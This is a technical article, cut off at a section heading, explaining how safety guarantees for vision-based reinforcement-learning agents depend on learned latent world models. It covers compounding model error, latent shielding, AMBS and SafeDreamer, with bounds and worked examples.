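# Safety guarantees that rest on learned latent world models in vision-based reinforcement learning

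## What a safety guarantee about a learned model does and does not say

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment, learns from reward which actions to take. In the vision-based form, the agent has only camera images to go on. A warehouse robot, for example, gets a small picture of the aisle at every step, but no list of positions and speeds. A single picture rarely shows everything the robot needs to know, such as how fast a trolley is rolling or what is behind a shelf. Many such agents therefore learn a compact model of how their surroundings change in response to their actions, then plan or practise inside the model, where crashes do no damage.

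A safety filter, also called a shield, can use the same model to test a proposed action and replace it if the model predicts a collision. Training can also rule out policies (rules for choosing actions) that collide too often in the model. Both methods give a guarantee relative to the model, which means it holds if the environment behaves as the learned model predicts. "The chance of a collision in the next 20 steps is below 1%" is then a claim about sequences of vectors that the model computes. Applying it to the robot in the aisle requires further assumptions, and small violations of those assumptions matter more than one might guess.

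### The latent world model

A latent world model consists of an encoder and a prediction rule. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image, often together with the previous latent state, into the current latent state, a compact vector that represents the agent's situation. The prediction rule computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the design that has since dominated this kind of work. It splits the latent state into a part $h_t$ that follows deterministically from the past and a part $z_t$ that is drawn at random. A model with only the deterministic part cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes, while a model with only the random part has trouble carrying information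 over many steps.

DreamerV3, the third generation of the Dreamer family of agents, uses an RSSM in the form that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, set out. Its core is four components, with $x_t$ for the image and $a_t$ for the action:

- recurrent state: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$
- encoder: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$
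- transition predictor: $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$
- decoder: $\hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$

At each real step, the agent updates $h_t$ from the previous latent state and action, and the encoder combines $h_t$ with the new image to produce $z_t$. The transition predictor predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. Training reduces the difference between the encoder's $z_t$ and the predicted one. It also trains the decoder to reconstruct the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, so that the vector they form together retains information about the scene. Other small networks predict reward from the same vector, and safety methods add one that predicts cost or failure.

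Since the transition predictor needs no image, the agent can use $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$, choose an action, update $h$, and predict again. Repeating these steps produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of latent states without new observations. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined rollouts of 16 steps, and another network, the critic, estimates the reward that would come afterwards. No camera image corrects the sequence, so an error at step 3 becomes part of the input at step 4.

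*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, a newer design than the RSSM, in which one transformer compresses video frames and another predicts the compressed frames from past ones and actions. The logic of a guarantee relative to the model is the same for Dreamer 4 as for the RSSM.

### A cost budget and a failure set

A safety guarantee requires a specification of what counts as safe. Papers on world models specify this in two ways, which are less similar than they appear.

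A constrained MDP (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard formalism for decisions in sequence) attaches a cost $c_t$ to each step as well as a reward $r_t$. The agent maximises expected total reward while expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative limits with an electric car, whose energy use before the next charging station must stay below what the battery holds. If the limit applies only to expected energy use, a car that arrives with plenty of charge on nine trips and runs out on the tenth can still satisfy it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separately lists a stricter version, in which the total cost must stay below the threshold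 with probability 1.

The other kind of specification defines a failure set, the states that count as failures, and requires the agent never to enter it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) consider a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them on the table. A spill is hard to express as a formula over joint angles, so they train a failure classifier, a learned function that predicts whether a latent state is unsafe. The agent must also avoid states that make failure inevitable. If the arm pulls hard enough on the bottom of the bag, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, even though none has left the bag yet. Methods of this type therefore compute a safety value for each latent state, which is negative when failure is predicted whatever the agent does.

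In a stochastic environment, a guarantee that the agent will never violate safety is usually too strong. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a guarantee with a horizon $n$ and a tolerance $\Delta$, which requires that, with probability at least $1-\Delta$, every state over the next $n$ steps satisfies the safety formula.

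A budget cannot replace such a limit. Suppose each step in contact with a wall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 1 per episode. One robot brushes the wall for one step in every episode. Another avoids the wall in 19 episodes out of 20 and scrapes along it for 20 steps in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 1 per episode and meet the budget, but the first has a violation (an event in the real environment or simulator that breaks the safety specification) in 100% of episodes and the second in 5%.

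A small enough budget does limit the probability of failure. When cost counts the steps in failure, the chance of at least one such step cannot exceed the expected number of them, so a budget of 0.05 keeps the chance at or below 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound by assigning a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to an unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to a safe one. Over $T+1$ steps these add up to the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$, so an expected total of zero or less keeps the violation probability within $\delta$. With discounting, which gives later steps less weight, this holds up to an error that vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1. A low violation probability, however, does not guarantee a low expected cost. The scraping robot has a violation probability of 5% but an expected cost of 1, twenty times the budget of 0.05. The two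 specifications are equivalent only when both limits are zero, because, as *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) notes, an episode's total cost is zero exactly if no state in it violates the safety property.

### From the model to the environment

Suppose planning in the model has produced a policy with an imagined collision risk below 1%. For the real risk to be close to that, four things have to be true:

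1. The latent state keeps what matters for safety. Situations that differ in danger do not end up as the same vector.
2. The predicted dynamics are accurate where the agent goes, which means where this policy takes it and not only where the training data came from.
3. The failure labels are right, so that the classifier or cost predictor flags the latent states that correspond to real failures.
4. The planner really solves the problem posed in the model, and the policy is as safe there as the calculation makes out.

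Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy write that even if they could solve their safety problem exactly, the assurance would reach no further than the data from which the world model and the failure classifier learned.

The premise about the latent state is the easiest to overlook, because errors measured in latent space cannot reveal its failure. An encoder that mapped every image to the same vector would make future latent states perfectly predictable but give the agent no information about the scene. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a loss on latent prediction alone favors encoders of roughly this kind because the encoder also defines the target, so it can lower the loss by making the target easier to predict. Dreamer's decoder counteracts this, but its loss gives no extra weight to pixels that show a hazard. The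 original RSSM was trained on 64-by-64-pixel images with what amounts to a squared error per pixel, and an obstacle that covers four of the 4,096 pixels makes up about 0.1% of the image. The latent state may still encode the obstacle, but the loss does not guarantee it.

Goodall and Belardinelli show that if the latent state carries all the information about the true state that past images and actions contain, then the error in predicting the next true state is at most the error in predicting the next latent state. They assume this condition holds, but whether a trained network meets it is an empirical question.

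Labels can also be hard to obtain. In a driving simulation that Nakamura and colleagues use, the simulator automatically labels every image from its record of the car's position. A robot in a kitchen has no such record, so people or extra sensors must supply the labels. Any class of failure that nobody labelled is missing from the model, however good the dynamics are.

Trust in the planner is the only premise that one can largely test without the real environment. In the same driving experiment, the latent state has 544 dimensions, too many for an exact solution, so a reinforcement-learning approximation is used instead. Anyone can check whether the approximate policy avoids the modelled failure set by running it through many imagined rollouts and counting the failures. However, the harder a planner searches for actions that look good in the model, the more likely it is to find ones that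 look good because the model is wrong.

### How one-step errors add up

There is a precise theory for the premise about dynamics. For a fixed policy, let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the real probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and let $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ be the model's. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. It equals 1 minus their overlap, which is the sum over all outcomes of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the distance between $P$ and $\hat P$ is at most $\varepsilon$ from every state, their overlap is therefore at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every state.

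Now take whole trajectories of $H$ steps from the same start. The probability of a trajectory is a product of one-step probabilities, and the smaller of two products is never less than the product of the smaller factors. So

$$\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_H} \min\big(P(s_{1:H}),\, \hat P(s_{1:H})\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_H} \prod_{t=1}^{H} \min\big(P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}),\, \hat P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\big) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)^H ,$$

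where the last inequality comes from summing over the final state, which leaves a factor of at least $1-\varepsilon$ whatever state came before, then over the one before it, and so on back to the start. Trajectory distributions with an overlap of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$ are at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$ apart. "The agent enters the failure set within $H$ steps" is an event about trajectories, and therefore

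$$\big|\Pr(\text{violation}) - \widehat{\Pr}(\text{violation})\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \;\le\; H\varepsilon .$$

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a more general version of this bound that also covers continuous state spaces, and shows that no smaller bound holds in general.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 20 steps, the bound is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 0.18. A model that is never off by more than one percentage point per step can therefore predict a risk of 1% when the real risk is near 19%. This can happen in an ordinary environment, for example when the predicted chance of hitting the wall is 0.05% per step and the real chance is 1.05%. At 100 steps, the bound allows a gap of 63 percentage points. To keep the gap to one percentage point over 20 steps, the one-step error has to stay below 0.0005.

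The gap in the wall example also exceeds a published bound. Goodall and Belardinelli, who use an argument of this type to justify a shield, conclude that the gap is at most $H\varepsilon/2$, which is 0.10 here. Their proof compares where the system is at each moment, averaged over time, which is not enough to bound the gap for an event that depends on the whole trajectory. Halving the one-step error that the theorem permits is enough to repair it.

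Cost budgets obey a similar rule. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) sharpens a classical bound on how far a policy's value can differ between a model and reality. If costs lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model predicts them correctly, the finite-horizon bound on the difference in expected total cost is $H - \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)/\varepsilon$. For the same 20 steps and 1% error, that is about 1.8, so an agent that meets a budget of 1 in the model may have a real expected cost as high as about 2.8. Lobel and Parr also note that the policy that is best in the model can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound.

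### Average error on collected data

The derivation assumes a limit on the model's error from every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that a limit on the error from safety-relevant states may be enough. The assumption can be relaxed, because the gap in violation probability is also at most the expected sum of one-step errors along the real trajectories that the policy produces. This bound does not depend on errors from states that the policy never visits. Jiang gives the corresponding bound for discounted reward.

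Training measures a different quantity, the model's average error over the collected data. Suppose 100 of 100,000 recorded steps from the warehouse come from a loading ramp. If the model is perfect on the flat and entirely wrong on the ramp, its average error is 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 in the calculation above. But for a policy that spends half its time on the ramp, the average error is 0.5. A bound on the policy's error therefore also depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the situations the policy visits. If the policy visits no situation more than $C$ times as often as the data do, its average error is at most $C$ times the average in the data. In this example, $C$ is 500. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates the same two factors in another form, with one term for the model's bias and one for how far the new policy departs from the policy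 that collected the data. According to the survey, some methods keep rollouts below about ten steps because error grows over long rollouts.

The training loss also does not measure total variation. A model that predicts a single next state and places an obstacle one centimetre off has a tiny squared error but a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, because the predicted and true distributions share no outcome. Jiang shows that squared error can still suffice if the value of a state changes smoothly with the state. This is a reasonable assumption for many rewards but a poor one at the edge of a failure set, where one centimetre separates a near miss from a collision.

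Dreamer's loss is closer to what the theory requires. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, between the encoder's output and the transition predictor's. Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence $K$ into a total variation distance of at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. But Hafner and colleagues switch this part of DreamerV3's loss off once it falls below 1 nat, the unit of the divergence, so that training can concentrate on the images and rewards. At 1 nat the inequality allows a distance of 0.71. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 would require a divergence of 0.0002 nats, five thousand times smaller. The model may well be much more accurate than this bound implies, since part of the loss reflects real randomness in the environment, but the loss does not guarantee that accuracy. Some methods instead estimate a bound on the error from data.

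In the original RSSM paper, Hafner and colleagues pointed out a further drawback of one-step training. Because real networks have limited capacity, the model that predicts single steps best is generally not the one that predicts best over a long rollout. A model with perfect one-step predictions would avoid this problem, since its predictions over many steps would also be perfect.

### Estimating where the model is wrong

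If errors are uneven, it would help to know where they are. The relevant uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited data and not from chance in the environment. For example, a robot is epistemically uncertain about a doorway it has never passed, and a few recordings would settle what happens there. But if a worker steps out of a familiar doorway half the time, more recordings would not make this predictable.

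The estimate usually comes from an ensemble, which is a set of predictors trained on the same task from different random starting points. On a dry floor, five predictors might put the robot 30 or 31 centimetres ahead after the next action. On a wet floor, which is out-of-distribution (unlike the data on which the model was trained), they might give 12, 25, 31, 44 and 60 centimetres. This spread, called ensemble disagreement, is only an indirect sign of error, because five predictors with the same weakness can all give the same wrong answer.

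In an RSSM, disagreement between predictors can also fall as the error grows. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained five one-step predictors alongside RSSMs on four simulated control tasks and followed imagined rollouts for 50 steps. From unfamiliar starting states, the disagreement was high at first, as it should be, but quickly dropped to the level seen from familiar ones. Meanwhile, the distance between the predicted and true body positions kept growing, and predicted rewards were systematically too high. They suggest that rollouts drift towards regions of latent space with plenty of training data, where the predictors agree, whether or not the real system would go there. The evidence for this drift is mostly visual, from two-dimensional projections that they present as observations and not as definitive findings, but they measured the widening gap between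 disagreement and error directly. They tested reward and not safety cost, but a cost predictor that reads the same drifting latent states has no obvious protection from the same problem.

Pessimism means judging safety by the worst outcome that the model's uncertainty allows. If five predictors put the risk of a collision at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9%, the average is 3% and the pessimistic figure is 9%. An agent with a 5% limit would proceed if it used the average, but not if it used the pessimistic figure. This protection is limited by the range of the predictions. If the true risk is 19%, even the pessimistic figure is too low. Nakamura and colleagues mention the option of taking the worst of several random samples from a single model. This guards against unlucky outcomes that the model can predict, but not against errors that all its samples share.

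Split conformal prediction bounds a model's error without assuming that the model is accurate. It uses held-out data to set a bound that the error on a new case stays within with a chosen probability. Suppose the robot makes 99 test runs of 20 steps each, none of them used in training, and engineers record the largest distance between its predicted and actual positions in each run. If the 95th smallest of these distances is 8 centimetres, the error on the next run stays within 8 centimetres with probability at least 95%, because that run's largest error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks. An inaccurate model gets a wide bound. The engineers use the largest error in each run because a separate 95% bound for each step would, if errors were independent, be exceeded at least once in 64% of runs. The 5% chance of exceeding the bound is an average over runs, so the errors that exceed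 it may all occur on the loading ramp.

The step about ranks assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the new cases and calibration cases would not change their joint probability. Runs on randomly chosen days in the same warehouse, with the same policy, roughly meet this assumption. Calibrating by day and deploying by night violates it, as does treating successive images from one run as separate cases. Safety filters also tend to violate it because they change what the robot does. The 99 runs took place without the filter, so with the filter on, the robot visits situations in different proportions from those in the calibration set. Engineers can calibrate again with the filter on, but the new bound changes the filter's behaviour again. Alternatively, they can use adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the bound as errors come in.

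## Shields that look ahead in a learned model: latent shielding and approximate model-based shielding

Shielding came to reinforcement learning from formal verification, where engineers prove properties of a system from an exact description of it. A classical shield needs such a description, usually a Markov decision process with a finite list of states and the probability of every move between them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to small grid worlds with lava. A program generates the decision process from the environment, and the shield computes the risk of every action in every state before training. During training, it only has to look up the risk of each proposed action.

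Checking one action at a time is enough to enforce a rule that nothing may ever go wrong. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain that a classical shield allows only actions that lead to safe states, so a system that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one. Rules that tolerate a small probability of failure are harder to enforce. A common kind of shield blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, and Heck and colleagues give an example in which two permitted actions together push the risk over the limit. Even the classical shield's guarantee holds only "within the assumed model".

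Nobody can write out such a model for camera images. Giacobbe and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem in Atari games with bounded prescience shielding (BPS), which runs the game's own program a few steps ahead. A warehouse robot has no such program. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), He, León and Belardinelli replaced the game's program with an RSSM that the agent learns from experience. They called the idea latent shielding and their version of it approximate bounded prescience shielding.

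### Latent shielding

The agent is an early version of Dreamer with one extra network, which labels each latent state as safe or unsafe. To train this network, He and colleagues assume that the environment reports at every step whether a violation has occurred. When the policy proposes an action, the shield works as follows:

1. It takes the proposed action in the world model and follows the policy for the rest of $H$ steps, with the option of adding a little noise to the policy's actions.
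2. It repeats this to get $N$ imagined trajectories, and counts a trajectory as unsafe if any latent state in it has the label "unsafe".
3. If the unsafe fraction exceeds a threshold, it rejects the action and tests the others in the same way until one passes. If none passes, the agent acts at random.

BPS may have to examine every possible sequence of actions, and their number grows exponentially with the horizon. Latent shielding samples only what the agent is likely to do, which takes much less computation but can miss a danger by chance. In the grid world described below, He and colleagues list 20 trajectories and a threshold of 0.15, so at least four trajectories have to be unsafe before the shield intervenes. If an action has a 25% risk under the model, the shield would still allow it 23% of the time.

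The labelling network trains together with the rest of the world model. Its violation loss is a weighted cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong labels most. The encoder trains on this loss too, which encourages it to keep whatever the labels depend on in the latent state. Image reconstruction alone does not provide this pressure. He and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their agent's imagined images looked more accurate than those of the other agents over ten steps, based on a visual comparison of one sequence of actions. Another reason they suggest is that the agent with BPS never entered an unsafe state, so it had no examples to teach it what one looks like. A learned shield has the same problem, because the better it works, the fewer failures it can learn from. He and colleagues accept that their agent has to visit unsafe states during training.

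He and colleagues also replace the normal reward with a fixed negative one whenever a violation occurs or the shield overrides an action. Over time the policy proposes fewer unsafe actions, so the shield intervenes less often. A fall in violations may therefore be due to the policy as much as to the shield, and He and colleagues do not test the two separately.

The shield is also phased in, because a labelling network with random initial weights might label every state unsafe. The shield would then keep the agent from exploring and collecting the data that would correct the labels. In the grid world, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until the 20th, in every second until the 30th, and permanently after that. Agents with this schedule earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents with the shield on from the start. The schedule leaves the agent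 unprotected at the start of training, when it has learned the least, but He and colleagues do not report how it affected violations.

### Violations with a learned and a true model

Only one of the two test environments, Visual Grid World, uses images. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and has to reach targets without entering red squares, either on one fixed grid or on randomly generated ones. In Cliff Driver, the agent reads its speed and its distance from a cliff edge, and tries to stop as close to the edge as it can. The controls sometimes stick, so the car repeats its previous action. The baselines are Dreamer without a shield, Dreamer with BPS, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which has no world model and tries to keep expected cost within a budget. Each cell below gives violations per test episode, then total violations during training, averaged over five agents.

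| Environment | Latent shield | No shield | BPS (true program) | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 0.30 / 1,262 | 2.25 / 2,306 | 0 / 0 | 13.43 / 16,455 |
| Grid, generated | 4.50 / 14,018 | 33.7 / 15,309 | 0 / 0 | 19.60 / 18,705 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 / 58 | 0 / 90 | 0 / 24 | 3.40 / 973 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.18 / 92 | 0.54 / 158 | 0.22 / 80 | 0.48 / 3,126 |

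The latent shield cut test violations by a factor of about seven on both kinds of grid. During training on generated grids, it cut violations by only 8%, well within the variation between agents.

The comparison with BPS shows the effect of model error most clearly. The grid world is deterministic and the agent can stand still, so it never has to enter a red square if it correctly predicts its next position. With BPS, which uses the true program, it never entered one. The latent shield's 4.5 violations per episode must therefore come from wrong predictions, wrong labels or the random action that the shield falls back on. He and colleagues do not say how many came from each. They concede that safety in the true environment "is not guaranteed" and depends on how faithfully the model captures the dynamics. They leave open whether a latent shield can have the formal guarantees of a symbolic one.

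### Approximate model-based shielding

Two years later, in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) tried to recover part of the guarantee by proving a bound for a shield with a perfect model. They left learned models to future work. Their next paper, which introduced approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), uses DreamerV3 and includes a theorem for learned models as well.

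AMBS trains two policies in imagination. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises cost, where each violation adds 10. When the shield rejects an action, the backup policy chooses the replacement, so the agent no longer falls back on random actions. AMBS also adds two safety critics, networks that estimate the discounted future cost of continuing with the task policy from a given latent state. The critics let the shield assess safety over 30 steps from rollouts of only 15, which avoids the model errors that build up over longer rollouts.

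The shield decides whether an imagined trajectory is safe from its total cost. With a discount factor of 0.997, a violation at step 30 adds $10 \times 0.997^{29}$, or about 9.17, and an earlier violation adds more, so a trajectory counts as unsafe if its cost reaches 9.17. This threshold works when every step is simulated, because each violation then either happens or does not. But a critic returns an average. Suppose every rollout ends in a state from which the task policy will crash within a few steps half of the time. A perfect critic would return an expected cost of about 5, which is below 9.17, so every trajectory would count as safe and the shield would estimate a risk of zero when the true risk is about 50%.

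Goodall and Belardinelli write that accurate critics allow a result similar to the one for fully simulated trajectories. That is plausible in a deterministic environment, but their Atari games are stochastic because they repeat the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. The shield also uses the lower of the two critics' estimates to avoid being overcautious, which makes trajectories look even safer. The theorems below do not cover this source of error, because they assume that the shield correctly classifies each sampled trajectory as safe or unsafe.

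### How many trajectories are enough

Let $\mu$ be the probability that the task policy stays safe for the next $n$ steps from the current state $s$. The shield estimates $\mu$ by the fraction of $m$ sampled trajectories that are safe. The first theorem assumes that it can sample from the true transition system. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\delta > 0$, the estimate is then within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ with probability $1-\delta$, provided that

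$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta} .$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of $m$ independent yes-or-no outcomes differs from the true probability by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula. To estimate a probability to within 0.05 at 99% confidence, the shield needs $200 \times \log 200$, or about 1,060 trajectories, however complicated the environment is.

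The second theorem is for trajectories sampled from a learned model $\hat{\mathcal T}$ of the true transition system $\mathcal T$. It assumes that, for all states $s$, the total variation distance between $\mathcal T(s' \mid s)$ and $\hat{\mathcal T}(s' \mid s)$ is at most some $\alpha \le \varepsilon/n$. The estimate is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true $\mu$ with probability $1-\delta$, provided that

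$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta} .$$

The proof splits $\varepsilon$ equally between model error and sampling error. Halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the number of trajectories required, so the same accuracy and confidence now take about 4,240 trajectories. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, instead assume a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$ from every state. By Pinsker's inequality, this limits the total variation distance to $\varepsilon/(2n)$, the stricter premise that the 2023 theorem needed.

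Both versions of AMBS sample 512 trajectories, with listed settings of $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and $\delta = 0.01$. At these settings, the first theorem requires 328 trajectories, but the second, which is the one that applies to a learned model, requires 1,309. With 512 trajectories, the second theorem allows a failure probability of 25%, or about 13% if only errors that make a state look too safe are counted. In the earlier Atari paper, which used the same number of trajectories and the same $\varepsilon$, Goodall and Belardinelli give $\delta$ as roughly 0.1. If an agent must stay safe with probability 90% over 30 steps, the shield adds $\varepsilon$ as a margin and accepts an action only if at least 99% of trajectories are safe. It therefore overrides the action if six or more of the 512 trajectories are unsafe.

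### What more sampling cannot fix

Drawing more trajectories takes only computing time and brings the estimate closer to the model's probability, but that probability may itself be wrong. If the model's one-step error is 0.005 from every state, then by the finite-horizon bound its 30-step probability can be off by up to $1-0.995^{30}$, or about 0.14. The table adds this model error to the sampling error at 99% confidence.

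| Trajectories | Sampling error | Model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 1,060 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A million trajectories from this model are not enough to check a rule that tolerates a 10% risk. A large sample can even mislead, because it gives a precise estimate of the risk in the model, which differs from the real risk.

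At the settings AMBS uses, the stricter premise limits the one-step error to 0.0015. In the 2024 version, the divergence has to stay below 0.0000045 nats from every state, but DreamerV3 stops reducing it at 1 nat, more than 200,000 times that limit. Training gives a reason to expect the error to fall, but not that far. Neither the Atari experiments nor the later ones on images measure the error or test the theory's assumption that the latent state keeps everything relevant in the history.

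The AMBS paper gives a formula for how much data would satisfy the premise when states can be counted. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next squares, trying each action about 14 million times from a given square is enough to reach the one-step error of 0.003 that the 2023 theorem allows. For the stricter limit of 0.0015, the formula gives four times as many tries. A model may become accurate with far less data, but the Atari agents had 10 million interactions altogether, in games with far more states.

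The shield's risk estimates could be checked directly on pixels without knowing the true dynamics. One could stop the shield from overriding actions, record its estimates at many moments and count how often a violation followed within 30 steps. If violations followed 8% of the risk estimates below 1%, something in the shield would be wrong, but the test would not show whether the fault was in the learned dynamics, the labels or the critics.

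### Violation counts as a test of the guarantee

The published counts allow a rougher test. If the chance of a violation within 30 steps never exceeded 10%, and each violation lasted a single step, there would be at most 0.1 violations per 30 steps on average. Goodall and Belardinelli's totals for shielded agents over 10 million interactions average 0.40 violations per 30 steps in the racing game Enduro, 0.20 in Double Dunk and 0.12 in Seaquest, but less than 0.04 in Assault and Kung-Fu Master. The three figures above 0.1 do not refute the theorem, because a crash may count as a violation for several steps, each total comes from a single run, and all include early training, for which Goodall and Belardinelli say there are few guarantees. But in Enduro, an agent that used the shield throughout training still violated the rules more than 130,000 times.

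Results on Safety Gym, where simulated robots steer around hazards using camera images, look better. In the task PointGoal1, the three shielded agents averaged between 9,400 and 13,900 violations after 1 million frames, and between 17,000 and 19,000 after 10 million. If the longer runs began like the shorter ones, the last 9 million frames had at most 0.03 violations per 30 frames, which is compatible with the 10% limit. However, the task policy here also learned from a penalty on expected cost, which Goodall and Belardinelli added because the policy and the shield otherwise kept competing for control. A cautious policy can keep violations low even if the shield's estimates are poor.

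A limit on each 30-step window also allows high risk over a whole episode. If the risk were 10% in each of 33 successive windows, the chance of at least one violation in an episode of about 1,000 steps would be 97%. To address this, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own share of a fixed risk budget for the episode. AMBS checks whether the task policy will stay safe and, if it predicts otherwise, hands control to the backup policy without checking that this is any safer. RECREG instead simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, to test whether the agent could still recover.

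For environments with a manageable number of states, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this keeps the risk of the whole episode within the budget, but the requirements become much stricter. Splitting a 5% budget evenly over 1,000 steps leaves 0.005% per step. To confirm a risk that low at 99% confidence, a shield would need about 92,000 sampled trajectories with no violations. With a 30-step horizon, the theorem would also require a one-step model error below two in a million. Goodall and Belardinelli say an even split is typically too conservative and suggest updating the remaining budget as the episode goes on. For the version that learns from pixels with DreamerV3, they offer safety guarantees only "under correct model calibration".

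## SafeDreamer: a cost limit enforced in imagination

A shield overrides the actions of a policy that was trained without it, and Goodall and Belardinelli found that the two can compete for control. The alternative is to build the safety limit into how the agent chooses or learns its actions. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) does this with DreamerV3. It adds a decoder that predicts cost from the latent state and a critic that estimates future cost, and it gives the agent a cost budget like that of a constrained MDP.

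### Expected cost under the learned model

Huang and colleagues take the usual constrained problem and replace the environment with a world model that has parameters $\phi$:

$$\max_\pi J^R_\phi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C_\phi(\pi) \le b ,$$

$$J^C_\phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 \sim \mu,\; s_{t+1} \sim \mathbb{P}_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),\; a_t \sim \pi\Big].$$

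Only the starting state $s_0$ comes from the real distribution $\mu$, and the model $\mathbb{P}_\phi$ generates every later state. The cost function $C$ appears in the equation as if it were known, but the algorithm uses the decoder's predictions, so the cost of each imagined state is also an estimate. Any guarantee therefore applies only to the model's predictions, and Huang and colleagues give no bound on the difference between $J^C_\phi$ and the real cost.

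### One planning step

The simplest of SafeDreamer's three variants, online safety-reward planning (OSRP), plans afresh before every action. It uses the constrained cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best, and samples again near those. With the published settings, one step goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current images into a latent state. The planner sets up a normal distribution for each of the next 15 actions.
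2. It draws 500 action sequences from these distributions and runs each through the world model.
3. For each imagined trajectory, it adds up the predicted costs over the $H = 15$ steps and scales the sum to the episode length $L$. The trajectory counts as safe if the result, $(L/H)\sum_t \gamma^t \hat c_t$, is below $b$.
4. If enough trajectories are safe, it drops the others and ranks the safe ones by predicted reward. If too few are, it ranks all 500 by predicted cost, lowest first.
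5. It fits new normal distributions to the top-ranked sequences and goes back to step 2. After six rounds, it draws one sequence from the final distributions and executes its first action.

Huang and colleagues set the cost limit $b$ to 2 per episode. With $L = 1{,}000$, a trajectory passes only if its predicted cost over 15 steps is below 0.03 (or 0.12 if $L$ counts decisions, since the agent repeats each action four times). A single confident prediction of contact, at a cost of 1, therefore rules a trajectory out. The limit is above zero because the cost decoder outputs small positive numbers even in safe states. With a limit of zero, they explain, every trajectory might fail the test, and planning would become too conservative to converge.

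When too few trajectories meet the cost limit, the planner still acts. Suppose a robot is sliding towards a pillar and all 500 trajectories end in contact. OSRP then looks for the action sequence with the least predicted contact and executes its first action. This is sensible, but the agent can act on a plan that its own model predicts will exceed the limit, without raising an alarm or stopping.

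Two further details weaken the guarantee, even if the model is accurate. First, the planner draws its final action sequence from a fitted normal distribution and does not test that sequence in a rollout. If half of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean of the distribution fitted to them lies in the middle, where the obstacle is. Repeated rounds of fitting tend to narrow the distribution to one side, but the algorithm does not check that this has happened. Second, the planner judges each candidate sequence by a single rollout, although the model's predictions are partly random. A sequence with a 25% chance of collision would look safe three times out of four, and a search through 500 candidates favours those that were lucky.

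### A price on cost

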